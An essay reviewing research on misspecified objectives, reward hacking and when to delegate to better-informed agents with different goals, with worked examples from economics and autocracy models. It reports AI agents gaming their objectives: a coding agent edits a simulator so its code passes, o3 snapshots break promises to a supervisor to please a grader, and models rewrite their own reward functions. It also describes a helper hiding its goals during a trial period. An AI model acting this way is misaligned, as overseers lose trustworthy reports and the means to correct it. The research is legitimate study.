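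As the networks grew, the agents generally scored higher on the faulty objective. For five of the nine objectives, the true score fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a network size where the agent switched strategies. One agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, a change that could not be predicted from the trend among the smaller networks. Motorway traffic kept moving and average speed rose, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

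The faulty objectives were not obviously bad. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the faulty and true scores had a strong positive correlation, and only the motorway case had a negative one. But a strong correlation gives less protection than it seems to. On the farm, the harvest is exactly four times the spending on water as long as there is idle money, but this perfect correlation breaks down as soon as the money runs out.

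Some faulty objectives did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, though the true score was the game's points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so the true score rose along with the reward.

In the insulin case, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, so the result was a failure only for a patient who cared most about cost.

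These were small agents in simulators, and the researchers chose the objectives because they were faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail.

### Mistaking a means for an end

An objective that leaves nothing out can also fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an objective that gives full credit for the person's real goal but also some credit for a step toward it.

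Their example has a starting state, an intermediate step and a goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 20, each move spent on the intermediate step is worth −1, and after each success the helper returns to the start, where it needs 100 moves on average to reach the step again. This loop earns 19 every 102 moves, or about 0.19 per move. Now suppose the objective mistakenly assigns the step +1 instead of −1. The loop then earns 0.21 per move under that objective, while standing still on the step earns 1. A helper that maximises the objective will stand on the step forever, which gives the person −1 per move, the worst possible result.

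This mistake arises easily when a system learns its objective from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Common reward-learning methods treat the choice as evidence that the person values the vegetables themselves, so they assign reward to states that people choose only because of what comes next. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned objective climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

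Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that is rewarded for each short success, and receives no further reward once the patient is cured, might keep her at one minute indefinitely. Their proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

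### How much a designer would have to specify

If faulty objectives are the problem, designers could try writing better ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's preferences a fixed objective must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

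One illustration is a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who noticed this could forbid it, but she could not list every such trick in advance.

They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold v. The threshold lies between what an agent achieves when it knows nothing, which is useless but harmless, and the much lower score of a capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective. Call that lower score q, after a small allowance for variance. Let p be the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must then contain at least

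(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))] bits.

If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the bracket comes to about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices proved unattainable. The alarming conclusion depends on these magnitudes and on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to the next.

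### Models that side with the grader

In all of this work, the helper pursues the objective it was given. Training can also produce a helper with an objective that nobody wrote down. When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or whatever the grader will score highly. The two models look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

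Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Other copies were trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If the swap shifts a model's behaviour toward what the grader now prefers, the model is following the grader.

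The tests began with trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. Anyone who ran the test only with documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty would have concluded that training had made o3 more honest.

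The model did this despite having information about what its developers wanted. In one transcript, chosen by Højmark and colleagues as an illustration, the late snapshot recalled that leadership regarded a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests did not pass, and broke the promise. As with the financial adviser and his fees, telling such a model more about what its developers want would not help.

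Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained some models to cheat on coding tests. These models also sided with the grader more. The gap between the two sets of documents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

The evidence for a trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and results were mixed on two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the same method did not show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce the effect, and researchers do not yet know what determines whether it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a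 trait more common.

### Evidence that stronger models do better

*SpecBench* (2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. It gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then scores their work on both the visible tests and a hidden set. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank with capability, although it never reached zero. The paper attributes this to stronger models being better at working out what the specification was meant to achieve. A helper like this would realise that the farmer wants water for the sake of the harvest.

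*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in small grid worlds where the agent sees a reward but not a separate safety score. Training on the reward reliably raised it, but the safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

These findings are compatible. *SpecBench* compares different models, while the grid-world experiments and the o3 study examine how training on a reward changes a model. A stronger model may better understand what people want but be no more inclined to do it if training rewarded something else.

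It is also unclear how far such experiments apply to ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews one in which models trained on increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of new cases. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour. But the researchers had arranged the tasks to encourage it, and according to the review, it is uncertain whether models would do this under natural conditions.

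### What the remedies cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can make the helper useful again. One is to freeze every attribute that the objective leaves out. On the farm, fertiliser stays at 4, water stays at 6, and the harvest is 24, just short of the maximum of 25. The size of the shortfall depends on the starting point. If the farmer had begun with 1 on water and 9 on fertiliser, freezing fertiliser would leave nothing more to spend on water, and the harvest would stay at 9. The helper also has to know which attributes to leave alone, which is hard when nobody can list everything that matters.

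The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person names the attributes that matter most to her at the margin. At the start, another unit of water adds 4 to the harvest and another unit of fertiliser adds 1, so the farmer names water. Once she has more water than fertiliser, she names fertiliser.

This works only if the helper wastes nothing, reducing an unmentioned attribute only to increase one in its objective. Without that assumption, she can guarantee no better than zero gain, which she gets by switching the helper off immediately. The helper must also change little between her checks, which is harder to ensure when it is more capable. A helper that can raise water from 1 to 9.7 between two checks will ruin the harvest before she can change its instructions. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions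 of both.

A third approach is to limit the helper's capability. In their 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information an objective may contain, some objective will improve on the starting point if it is optimised by some limited amount. Developers already apply limits of this kind when they keep a language model close to its earlier, pretrained version or stop training early. But these limits also reduce how much the helper can help. A farmer who stops her helper when water reaches 3 harvests 12 and gives up another 12. For this reason, Marklund and colleagues are more interested in helpers that keep learning what people want while they work.

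The theorem does not identify the point at which to stop. The farmer can find the peak by measuring her harvest after each increase in water, but many designers can rarely observe the outcome they care about, and a helper may change strategy too suddenly for them to react. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents without using the true score, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

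## When is it worth letting an abler agent with different goals decide?

A helper with different goals can still be worth having, as the farmer's was until it began diverting money from fertiliser. Delegating means letting the helper choose the action, so the beneficiary has to judge in advance whether its choices will be better for her than her own.

Herrmann and colleagues treat deferring to such a helper as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. The person deciding weighs the helper's *accuracy* (how well its beliefs fit the facts), its *alignment* (how closely its utility function matches hers) and its *reach* (the options and problems open to it). She may be unsure about all three. They point out that earlier economic models, including Dessein's comparison of delegating with asking for advice, assume that she knows how the helper's interests differ from hers.

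### A box with three possible payoffs

In the first example, a closed box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The beneficiary can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Without help, she opens every box because doing so yields an average of (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2.

The helper has an advantage because it learns one value that is not in the box before deciding. If it shares her goals, it opens the box after ruling out −5, since only 3 and 8 remain, or after ruling out 3, since −5 and 8 average 1.5. It leaves the box shut after ruling out 8, since −5 and 3 average −1.

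Now suppose the helper's goals differ from hers. Opening a box might be worth 4 more to the helper than to her, as if the helper earned a commission, or 3 less, as if the helper had to do the work. The table shows what she receives in each of the six equally likely cases.

| In the box | Ruled out | Same goals | Opening worth 4 more to helper | Opening worth 3 less to helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
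| −5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

The helper with the commission opens every box, so its extra information makes no difference. The reluctant helper never opens a box containing −5, but it also leaves half of the winning boxes shut. If she thinks these two helpers equally likely, delegating is worth about 1.92 to her. That is slightly less than the 2.00 she gets alone, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict with a score that also counts avoided losses and missed gains. (They print a total gain of 32/12 where their own table adds up to 43/12, but the verdict holds with either figure.)

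If the helper could see what is in the box, then with the commission it would open the 3 and the 8 but leave the −5 shut, because −5 + 4 is still a loss. She would average 3.67, the highest possible average. The reluctant helper would open the 8 and be indifferent about the 3. If it left the 3 shut, she would average 2.67, and delegating to a helper of unknown type would be worth about 3.17. If it opened boxes when indifferent, delegating would be worth 3.67. Either way, she should now delegate, even though the helper's goals differ from hers as much as before.

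Better knowledge doesn't always make up for a difference in goals, though. If a commission made opening a box worth 6 more to the helper than to her, the helper would gain even from a −5, so it would open every box and she would get 2.00 whatever it knew. A helper that can rule out one value opens every box if its commission is above 1, while one with perfect knowledge does so only if its commission is above 5. Greater accuracy therefore lets her tolerate a larger difference in goals, up to a limit.

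A helper that wanted her to lose would be more dangerous the more it knew. If it knew nothing about the contents, it would leave the box shut, because opening it would gain her 2 on average. With perfect knowledge, it would open only the boxes containing −5, and she would average −1.67.

### Delegating everything

One box is a very limited form of delegation. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what a person would have to think of an expert to give it power of attorney over every decision. They initially set aside differences in goals, so that only beliefs matter.

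Their answer is a condition called *total trust*. A person totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity X and any threshold t, learning that the expert expects X to be at least t would lead her to expect X to be at least t too. In symbols, E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, where E_π is her expectation and E is the expert's. They prove that she would be willing to let the expert make every decision if and only if she totally trusts it.

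A house sale shows why a gap in trust matters. Suppose an owner would expect her house to fetch only £280,000 at auction whenever she learned that her estate agent expected at least £300,000. A buyer offers just under £300,000. The agent wants the best price for her, so he chooses the auction whenever he expects £300,000 or more. In those cases she expects to lose nearly £20,000 compared with accepting the offer, so she should keep this decision for herself. Someone could construct a similar choice for any such gap. By the theorem, if there are no such gaps, she doesn't need to keep any decision.

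Herrmann and colleagues then allow the goals to differ. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision only if the helper shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and goals. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

The helper with perfect knowledge and a commission of 4 shows why the condition is so strict. It makes no mistakes with the original box, but only because none of the three payoffs lies between −4 and 0. If the box could also contain −2, the helper would open it and she would lose. Someone who delegates every decision must expect to meet such a box eventually. The proof likewise takes two acts that she and the helper rank differently and makes them the only options. It assumes that acts can be combined freely, so that some pairs of options differ only in the situation where the parties disagree. It also assumes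 that the helper is certain of its own beliefs and goals and might break a tie either way.

Someone who delegates only certain kinds of decisions can avoid the cases where she and the helper disagree. Dorst and colleagues observe that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

Even within the forecaster's subject, she needn't agree with him for delegating to be worthwhile. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The forecaster will say either 60% or 40%, but she considers him so underconfident that she would take 60% to mean certain rain and 40% to mean none. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, he will take the bet exactly when it is going to rain. At any other price he will do what she would have done unaided. So she loses nothing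 by delegating rather than deciding without him, but if x were 0.9 and he said 60%, he would refuse a bet that she would want to take after hearing his forecast. *local trust*, a LessWrong post, concludes from cases like this that a forecaster's probabilities can be a better basis for action than her prior ones, but that her probabilities after hearing the forecast are better still.

### Access to other problems

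In both examples, the helper faces the same decisions she would have. A helper with greater reach faces decisions that would never have come to her. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations, and manipulation techniques that people lack.

Another of their examples isolates this effect. The beneficiary can come across three boxes, all equally likely. The first contains −6, 3 or 9 and averages 2, so she opens it. The second contains −8, −4 or 12 and averages zero. The third contains −10, 2 or 3 and averages −1.67, so she leaves it shut and gets zero. Her overall average is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The helper has the same goals and knows no more than she does, but it can also come across two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. Delegating to it is worth (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90.

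She could therefore pay the helper a fee of up to 1.23 and still come out ahead. The middle row of the next table repeats this example and adds a helper that values each opening at 4 more than she does. In the bottom row, two boxes that always contain −3 replace the two better ones.

| Boxes the helper can come across | Same goals | Opening worth 4 more to helper |
|---|---|---|
| Her three | 0.67 | 0.11 |
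| Her three and two good ones | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| Her three and two bad ones | 0.40 | −1.13 |

The helper with the commission would be a bad choice if she had only her three boxes, because it also opens the third. If two good boxes are added, it gets her more than twice what she could get alone, but if two bad ones are added, it opens those as well and she loses money. Even the helper with the same goals does worse than she would alone when the bad boxes are added, because although it leaves them shut, it uses two turns in five on boxes that are worth nothing.

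Herrmann and colleagues note that even a helper trying to minimise a person's payoff would be worth employing if the helper's worst option was better for her than her own best option.

### Rulers and their viziers

In these examples, the helper's goals stay fixed however much it knows, but in politics a subordinate's knowledge can affect whose side he takes. The political scientist Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence, published in 2011. In The Moscow Times' *why yes men are so incompetent* (2013), one of the two explained its main argument, that competent subordinates tend to recognise a leader's weaknesses and switch sides, so dictators generally prefer less competent, more loyal people. He called it a "toy model", good for illustrating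 a mechanism but not for precise forecasts.

This example uses invented numbers and a newer version of the model, from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026). A ruler is vulnerable to a challenger one time in five. She doesn't know when, but she can take costly precautions that always keep her safe. Her vizier gets a sign of whether she is vulnerable, which is right 75% of the time if he is mediocre and 95% if he is competent. He can report it honestly, or tell her she is safe when he thinks she is in danger. If he lies, the challenger pays him twice his wage if she falls, but if she survives, she finds out and pays him nothing.

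The vizier benefits from lying if he is more than 50% sure that she will fall. When a mediocre vizier sees a sign of danger, the probability that she is vulnerable is 0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 43%, so he warns her. For a competent vizier, the same calculation gives 83%, so he lies.

With the mediocre vizier, the ruler falls 5% of the time, when he misses the danger. A loyal competent vizier would reduce this to 1%. But a competent vizier who lies never warns her, so she falls whenever she is vulnerable, which is 20% of the time. She could buy his loyalty with a higher wage, but the wage would have to reach 83% of what the challenger offers, compared with 43% for the mediocre vizier.

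She would not want a complete fool either. A vizier whose sign was no better than a coin toss would miss the danger half the time, and she would take precautions half the time, usually when there was no danger.

In the 2026 model, viziers differ in how much they favour the opposition, and the ruler can't see this. Suppose the challenger would reward only half of the candidates for vizier, and she can't tell which half. With a competent vizier, she has a 10.5% chance of falling and takes precautions 11.5% of the time. With a mediocre one, she has a 5% chance of falling but takes precautions 35% of the time, because he raises more false alarms. Count the harm to her of taking precautions as 1. If losing power is three times as bad, her average loss is 0.43 with the competent vizier and 0.50 with the mediocre one, so she should choose the competent one. If it is five times as bad, the losses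 are 0.64 and 0.60, and the mediocre one is the better choice.

Egorov and Sonin argue that repression leads rulers to choose advisers who know less. A ruler who has repressed the opposition can expect harsher treatment if she falls, so she has more to lose from a betrayal. The less knowledgeable advisers then give her worse advice on everything, including decisions where nobody has any reason to betray her. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain disastrous choices such as the invasion of Ukraine.

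The mechanism requires that the knowledge that makes a subordinate useful also lets him judge when to defect. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gets a similar result without this assumption. In his model, subordinates are competent at a separate task, such as running the economy, and may find work under the next ruler. The less competent ones are again more loyal. Dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner, while those who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often.

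### Rulers who choose competence

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reach the opposite conclusion about generals. They object that competence in Egorov and Sonin's original model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat an enemy. In their model, a general's strength is his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him, so a general of competence 2 needs only three units of resources to be as strong as a general of competence 1 with six. A ruler who fears a coup should therefore hire the most competent general available and give him fewer resources.

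A general who seizes power must also fight the enemy himself, so a strong enemy gives him a reason to stay loyal. Suppose ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth 0.4, a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1, and the ruler's own guard has strength 1. By McMahon and Slantchev's formula, a general of strength 2 stays loyal only if the enemy's strength is at least 3.3, and a general of strength 3 only if it is at least 7.5. A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup, though sometimes only by leaving the army too weak for its task. If only the general knows, the ruler may give him an army big enough for a strong enemy and face a coup if the enemy turns out to be weak.

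In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) is less optimistic about competent armies. They often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising, even if they would never attempt a coup. In his model, a competent army is loyal only when the rebels threaten the whole elite, and rulers prioritize competence only in narrow circumstances.

Gehlbach and two colleagues model a ruler whose subordinate may try to replace him. Rulers who recruit anyone generally avoid both the least and the most competent candidates, as when Stalin relied on Molotov. More competent rulers accept more competent subordinates, and Gehlbach's example is Atatürk, who governed for years with İsmet İnönü. A ruler too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle may have no deputy, as with Idi Amin. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's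 *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents are also more tempted to seize power because they would be better at keeping it.

Egorov and Sonin list five empirical studies, published between 2015 and 2024, that confirm the trade-off in different settings. But a trade-off is compatible with all of these models. Even in McMahon and Slantchev's, the ruler weakens his army to keep a competent general loyal.

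### Repeated dealings, irreversible losses and hidden goals

The vizier in the worked example serves only once. If honest service also earned him another year's wage, reporting the danger would be worth two wages to him and lying would be worth about 1.65, so the competent vizier would tell the truth. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) apply the economics of such ongoing relationships, where incentives work without perfectly enforceable contracts, to dictatorships in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*. A shared past can also help. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last unusually long because leaders and commanders who fought together believe each other's promises.

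Repetition also lets the beneficiary learn by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues simulated someone who alternates between deciding and delegating and gradually favours whichever has given better results. The simulated learner reliably found the right choice when payoffs varied little, but learning can take a long time when payoffs vary as much as −5, 3 and 8. The beneficiary would need about 120 boxes each way to distinguish an average of 3.17 from 2.00 with reasonable confidence, and more than 25,000 each way to distinguish 1.92 from 2.00. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

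Averages can also mislead when a loss is irreversible. Suppose the beneficiary will be offered ten boxes, but a single −5 ruins her and ends the game. If she opens every box, she can expect a total of only 5.9, because she will probably be ruined within two or three boxes. The reluctant helper, which can rule out one value and regards opening as worth 3 less than she does, never opens a box that might contain −5. It was the worst of the three helpers in the original example, but here it earns her 18.3 on average if it judges each box on its own. The helper with the commission opens everything, so it does no better than she would alone. When ruin is possible, the direction in which a helper's goals differ from hers can therefore matter more than the size of the difference.

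A helper may also hide its goals. Herrmann and colleagues model a beneficiary who is uncertain about the helper's goals, but not a helper that tries to mislead her about them. A helper that gains from opening any box could leave the −5 boxes shut during a trial period, until she stopped checking. The helper would then look excellent in her records, and more trials of the same kind would only make her more confident in it. Egorov and Sonin model an adviser who conceals his sympathies, and *Friend or Foe* (2025) models delegation to an AI that may or may not be aligned.

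People can misjudge a helper's goals even when it hides nothing. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people project human preferences, especially their own, onto generative AI. The paper's model shows how this can distort the choice to delegate when deciding for oneself takes attention. Someone who assumes the AI would choose as she does has little reason to spend that attention, even when the AI would choose very differently.

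## Does a better-informed adviser give more useful advice when its interests differ?

The beneficiary can keep the decision and ask the helper only for advice. But a helper who knows that she will act on his advice has a reason to slant it. Economists call advice *cheap talk* when the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and nobody can check or enforce it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model.

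### An adviser who wants a little more

Suppose a client must decide what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share for her, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows x, but she does not. He earns a commission, so he would like her to invest x + b, where b is his bias, which she knows. He sends her a message, and she chooses a share. She then loses the square of the distance between her choice and x, and he loses the square of the distance between her choice and x + b. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies this model to financial advisers of this kind.

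If b is 0.1 and she believes whatever he says, he will say 0.4 when the right share is 0.3. If she learns to subtract 0.1, he will say 0.5. So she can't rely on him for an exact figure.

To find out what she can rely on, we look for an *equilibrium*, in which he talks and she responds in such a way that neither could do better by changing alone. Her beliefs must also follow by Bayes' rule from the way he talks. There is always what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which he talks at random and she ignores him.

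When b is 0.1, there is also an equilibrium with two messages. The adviser says "low" if x is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. She responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If x is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If x is 0.2, he wants 0.3, so he truthfully says "low", because "high" would make her invest far more than even he wants.

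At each boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With b at 0.1, three intervals would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In general, the number of intervals N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under more general assumptions too, the adviser in effect reports only which interval the state lies in.

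Within an interval of length ℓ, the client's average squared error is ℓ²/12. Weighting the two intervals by their lengths gives (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The general formula for her expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes the intervals unequal. Without advice she would invest 0.5 and lose an average of 1/12, or 0.083. This adviser's two words reduce her loss by more than 60%. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is possible and nothing he says is credible.

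These figures assume that the two settle on the most informative equilibrium. Both prefer it, but the model also allows a babbling equilibrium, in which the advice carries no information.

### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

If the client let the adviser decide, he would invest x + 0.1 every time and she would lose 0.1², or 0.01, about a third of what she loses by taking his advice. The table compares the options for other biases. In the last column, the adviser decides but may not invest more than 1 − b.

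| Bias b | Intervals | Loss with advice | Loss if adviser decides | Loss if he decides under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no advice) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no advice) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

An adviser who makes the decision uses everything he knows, so the client loses only from his bias. If he only advises, she also loses the detail he cannot credibly pass on. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes that, in general, a principal should delegate the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform case, Ottaviani shows that delegating is better than asking for advice whenever advice would convey any information.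 Delegating is also better than deciding alone until the bias, b, reaches about 0.29. When b is between 0.25 and 0.29, the client should therefore let the adviser decide even though his advice would convey no information.

Delegating the decision works only if the principal cannot take it back. When the adviser invests 0.4, she can infer that the right share was 0.3 and will want to correct it. If he expects her to do so, his choice again serves only as advice. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

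Other assumptions weaken the case for letting the adviser decide. For a yes-or-no decision, *Accept or Reject* finds that informative advice to an uninformed client leads to the same outcome as delegation. Ottaviani shows that if the client thinks her adviser is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little, advice can reduce her loss to 0.0087, slightly below the 0.01 from letting him decide. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2023) studies decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown, and finds an equilibrium in which the adviser's advice leads to exactly the action he would have chosen with full authority. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the adviser choose what to learn. An adviser who will make the decision learns only what he would like to do, while one who has to persuade the client may learn things that are equally useful to both,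 so asking for advice can be better than delegating.

All of this assumes that the client understands the adviser's incentives. Ottaviani also considers an adviser who knows that some clients take advice literally but can't tell which ones. If half of them do, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 recommends x + 0.2 to everyone. The sophisticated clients subtract 0.2 and learn the exact truth, which they could not have done if all clients were sophisticated. The naive ones invest 0.2 too much and lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if everyone were naive. Educating some clients therefore harms the rest. (The model allows recommendations above 100%, and Ottaviani suspects that the result may not hold if these are ruled out.)

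### When the adviser makes fewer mistakes

So far the adviser has known x exactly. In another version of Ottaviani's model, he gets a signal that is right with probability t and is otherwise a random number, and he can't tell which. Each interval must now be 4b/t longer than the last, so an unreliable adviser behaves as if he were more biased. The client moves less money in response to a weak signal, so exaggerating no longer risks making her move too much.

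With b at 0.1, an adviser who is right 40% of the time or less can tell her nothing credible, and her loss stays at 0.083. Her loss falls to 0.063 if he is right 70% of the time, and to 0.031 if he has perfect knowledge. Although his bias stays the same whatever he learns, a better-informed adviser is more useful here because what he says is more often true and he has more reason to say it honestly.

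### When knowledge creates a conflict

A different kind of knowledge can make the adviser useless. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example in which a dealer offers a collector a piece of art that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a bad fake. If she sells a bad fake, she will probably lose her reputation. If there is no sale, both get a payoff of zero.

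| Piece | Dealer's payoff from a sale | Collector's payoff from a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | 1 | −5 |
| Bad fake | −5 | −5 |

A dealer who can tell all three apart wants to sell originals and good fakes, so she would recommend both. A collector who followed her recommendation would average (1 − 5)/2 = −2. He therefore never buys, and both end up with zero.

If the dealer knows whether a piece is a fake but not how good a fake it is, selling a fake would bring her −2 on average, so she recommends only originals. The collector can believe her, and each of them averages ⅓. If she knew nothing, he would lose 3 on average by buying, so there would again be no sale. Knowing whether a piece is a fake therefore helps them both, but also knowing how good the fake is removes that benefit, because the quality of a fake matters to her and not to him.

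Arieli and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, any restriction on the adviser's information that makes her better off leaves the listener at least as well off too. A dealer could therefore gain by refusing to examine her fakes, provided collectors could see that she had refused. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) likewise find that learning more can strengthen an adviser's temptation to misreport and lower his own payoff. In their model, it matters most that the two sides' gains from an action rise and fall together as the facts change, not just that both sides rank the actions alike in one situation.

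Public information can have the same effect. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) describe a headquarters choosing how much capacity to build. A regional manager knows the local conditions, and a public study forecasts demand. The manager always wants more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap is wider when demand is strong. A forecast of strong demand therefore makes her account of local conditions less credible, although it contains no information about them.

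In the investment client's case, sharing the demand forecast with the manager can increase the average loss. Suppose her bias is 0.1 when demand is weak and 0.26 when it is strong, and both are equally likely. If everyone sees the forecast, she gives two-interval advice when demand is weak and no credible advice when it is strong, for an average loss of 0.057. If only headquarters sees it, she expects a bias of 0.18 and always gives two-interval advice, and the average loss falls to 0.053. Headquarters can still use the forecast for its own planning.

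Publishing is sometimes better than secrecy. With a bias of 0.02 when demand is weak and 0.3 when it is strong, publishing gives a slightly lower loss, because the manager can then make five distinctions when demand is weak. In Jain and Roy's calculations for a headquarters that has no private copy of the data, the best study was partially revealing in about 38% of cases. The more elaborate studies they recommend improved on both full revelation and silence by at most about 10%.

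### When the adviser can show evidence

Advisers often have evidence that others can check, so they can't make facts up, but they can still choose which ones to share. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies an adviser who has several genuine observations, each equal to the truth plus some random error, and can pass on only one. An adviser who shares the listener's preferences picks the observation closest to the truth, while one with very different preferences picks the most extreme observation in the direction he favors. The listener expects this and corrects for the average slant, but she cannot correct for how much the most extreme observation varies from one occasion to the next.

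A listener may therefore do better with a like-minded friend who has few facts than with an expert who has many. Suppose that both advisers know the truth but can convey it only by citing a fact, and that errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. With a scale of 1, a friend who has two facts leaves the listener with an average squared error of 0.5. For an expert with very different preferences and a great many facts, it is about 1.6, and further facts do not reduce it. (A friend with a single fact would leave an error of 2, so even here some knowledge is necessary.)

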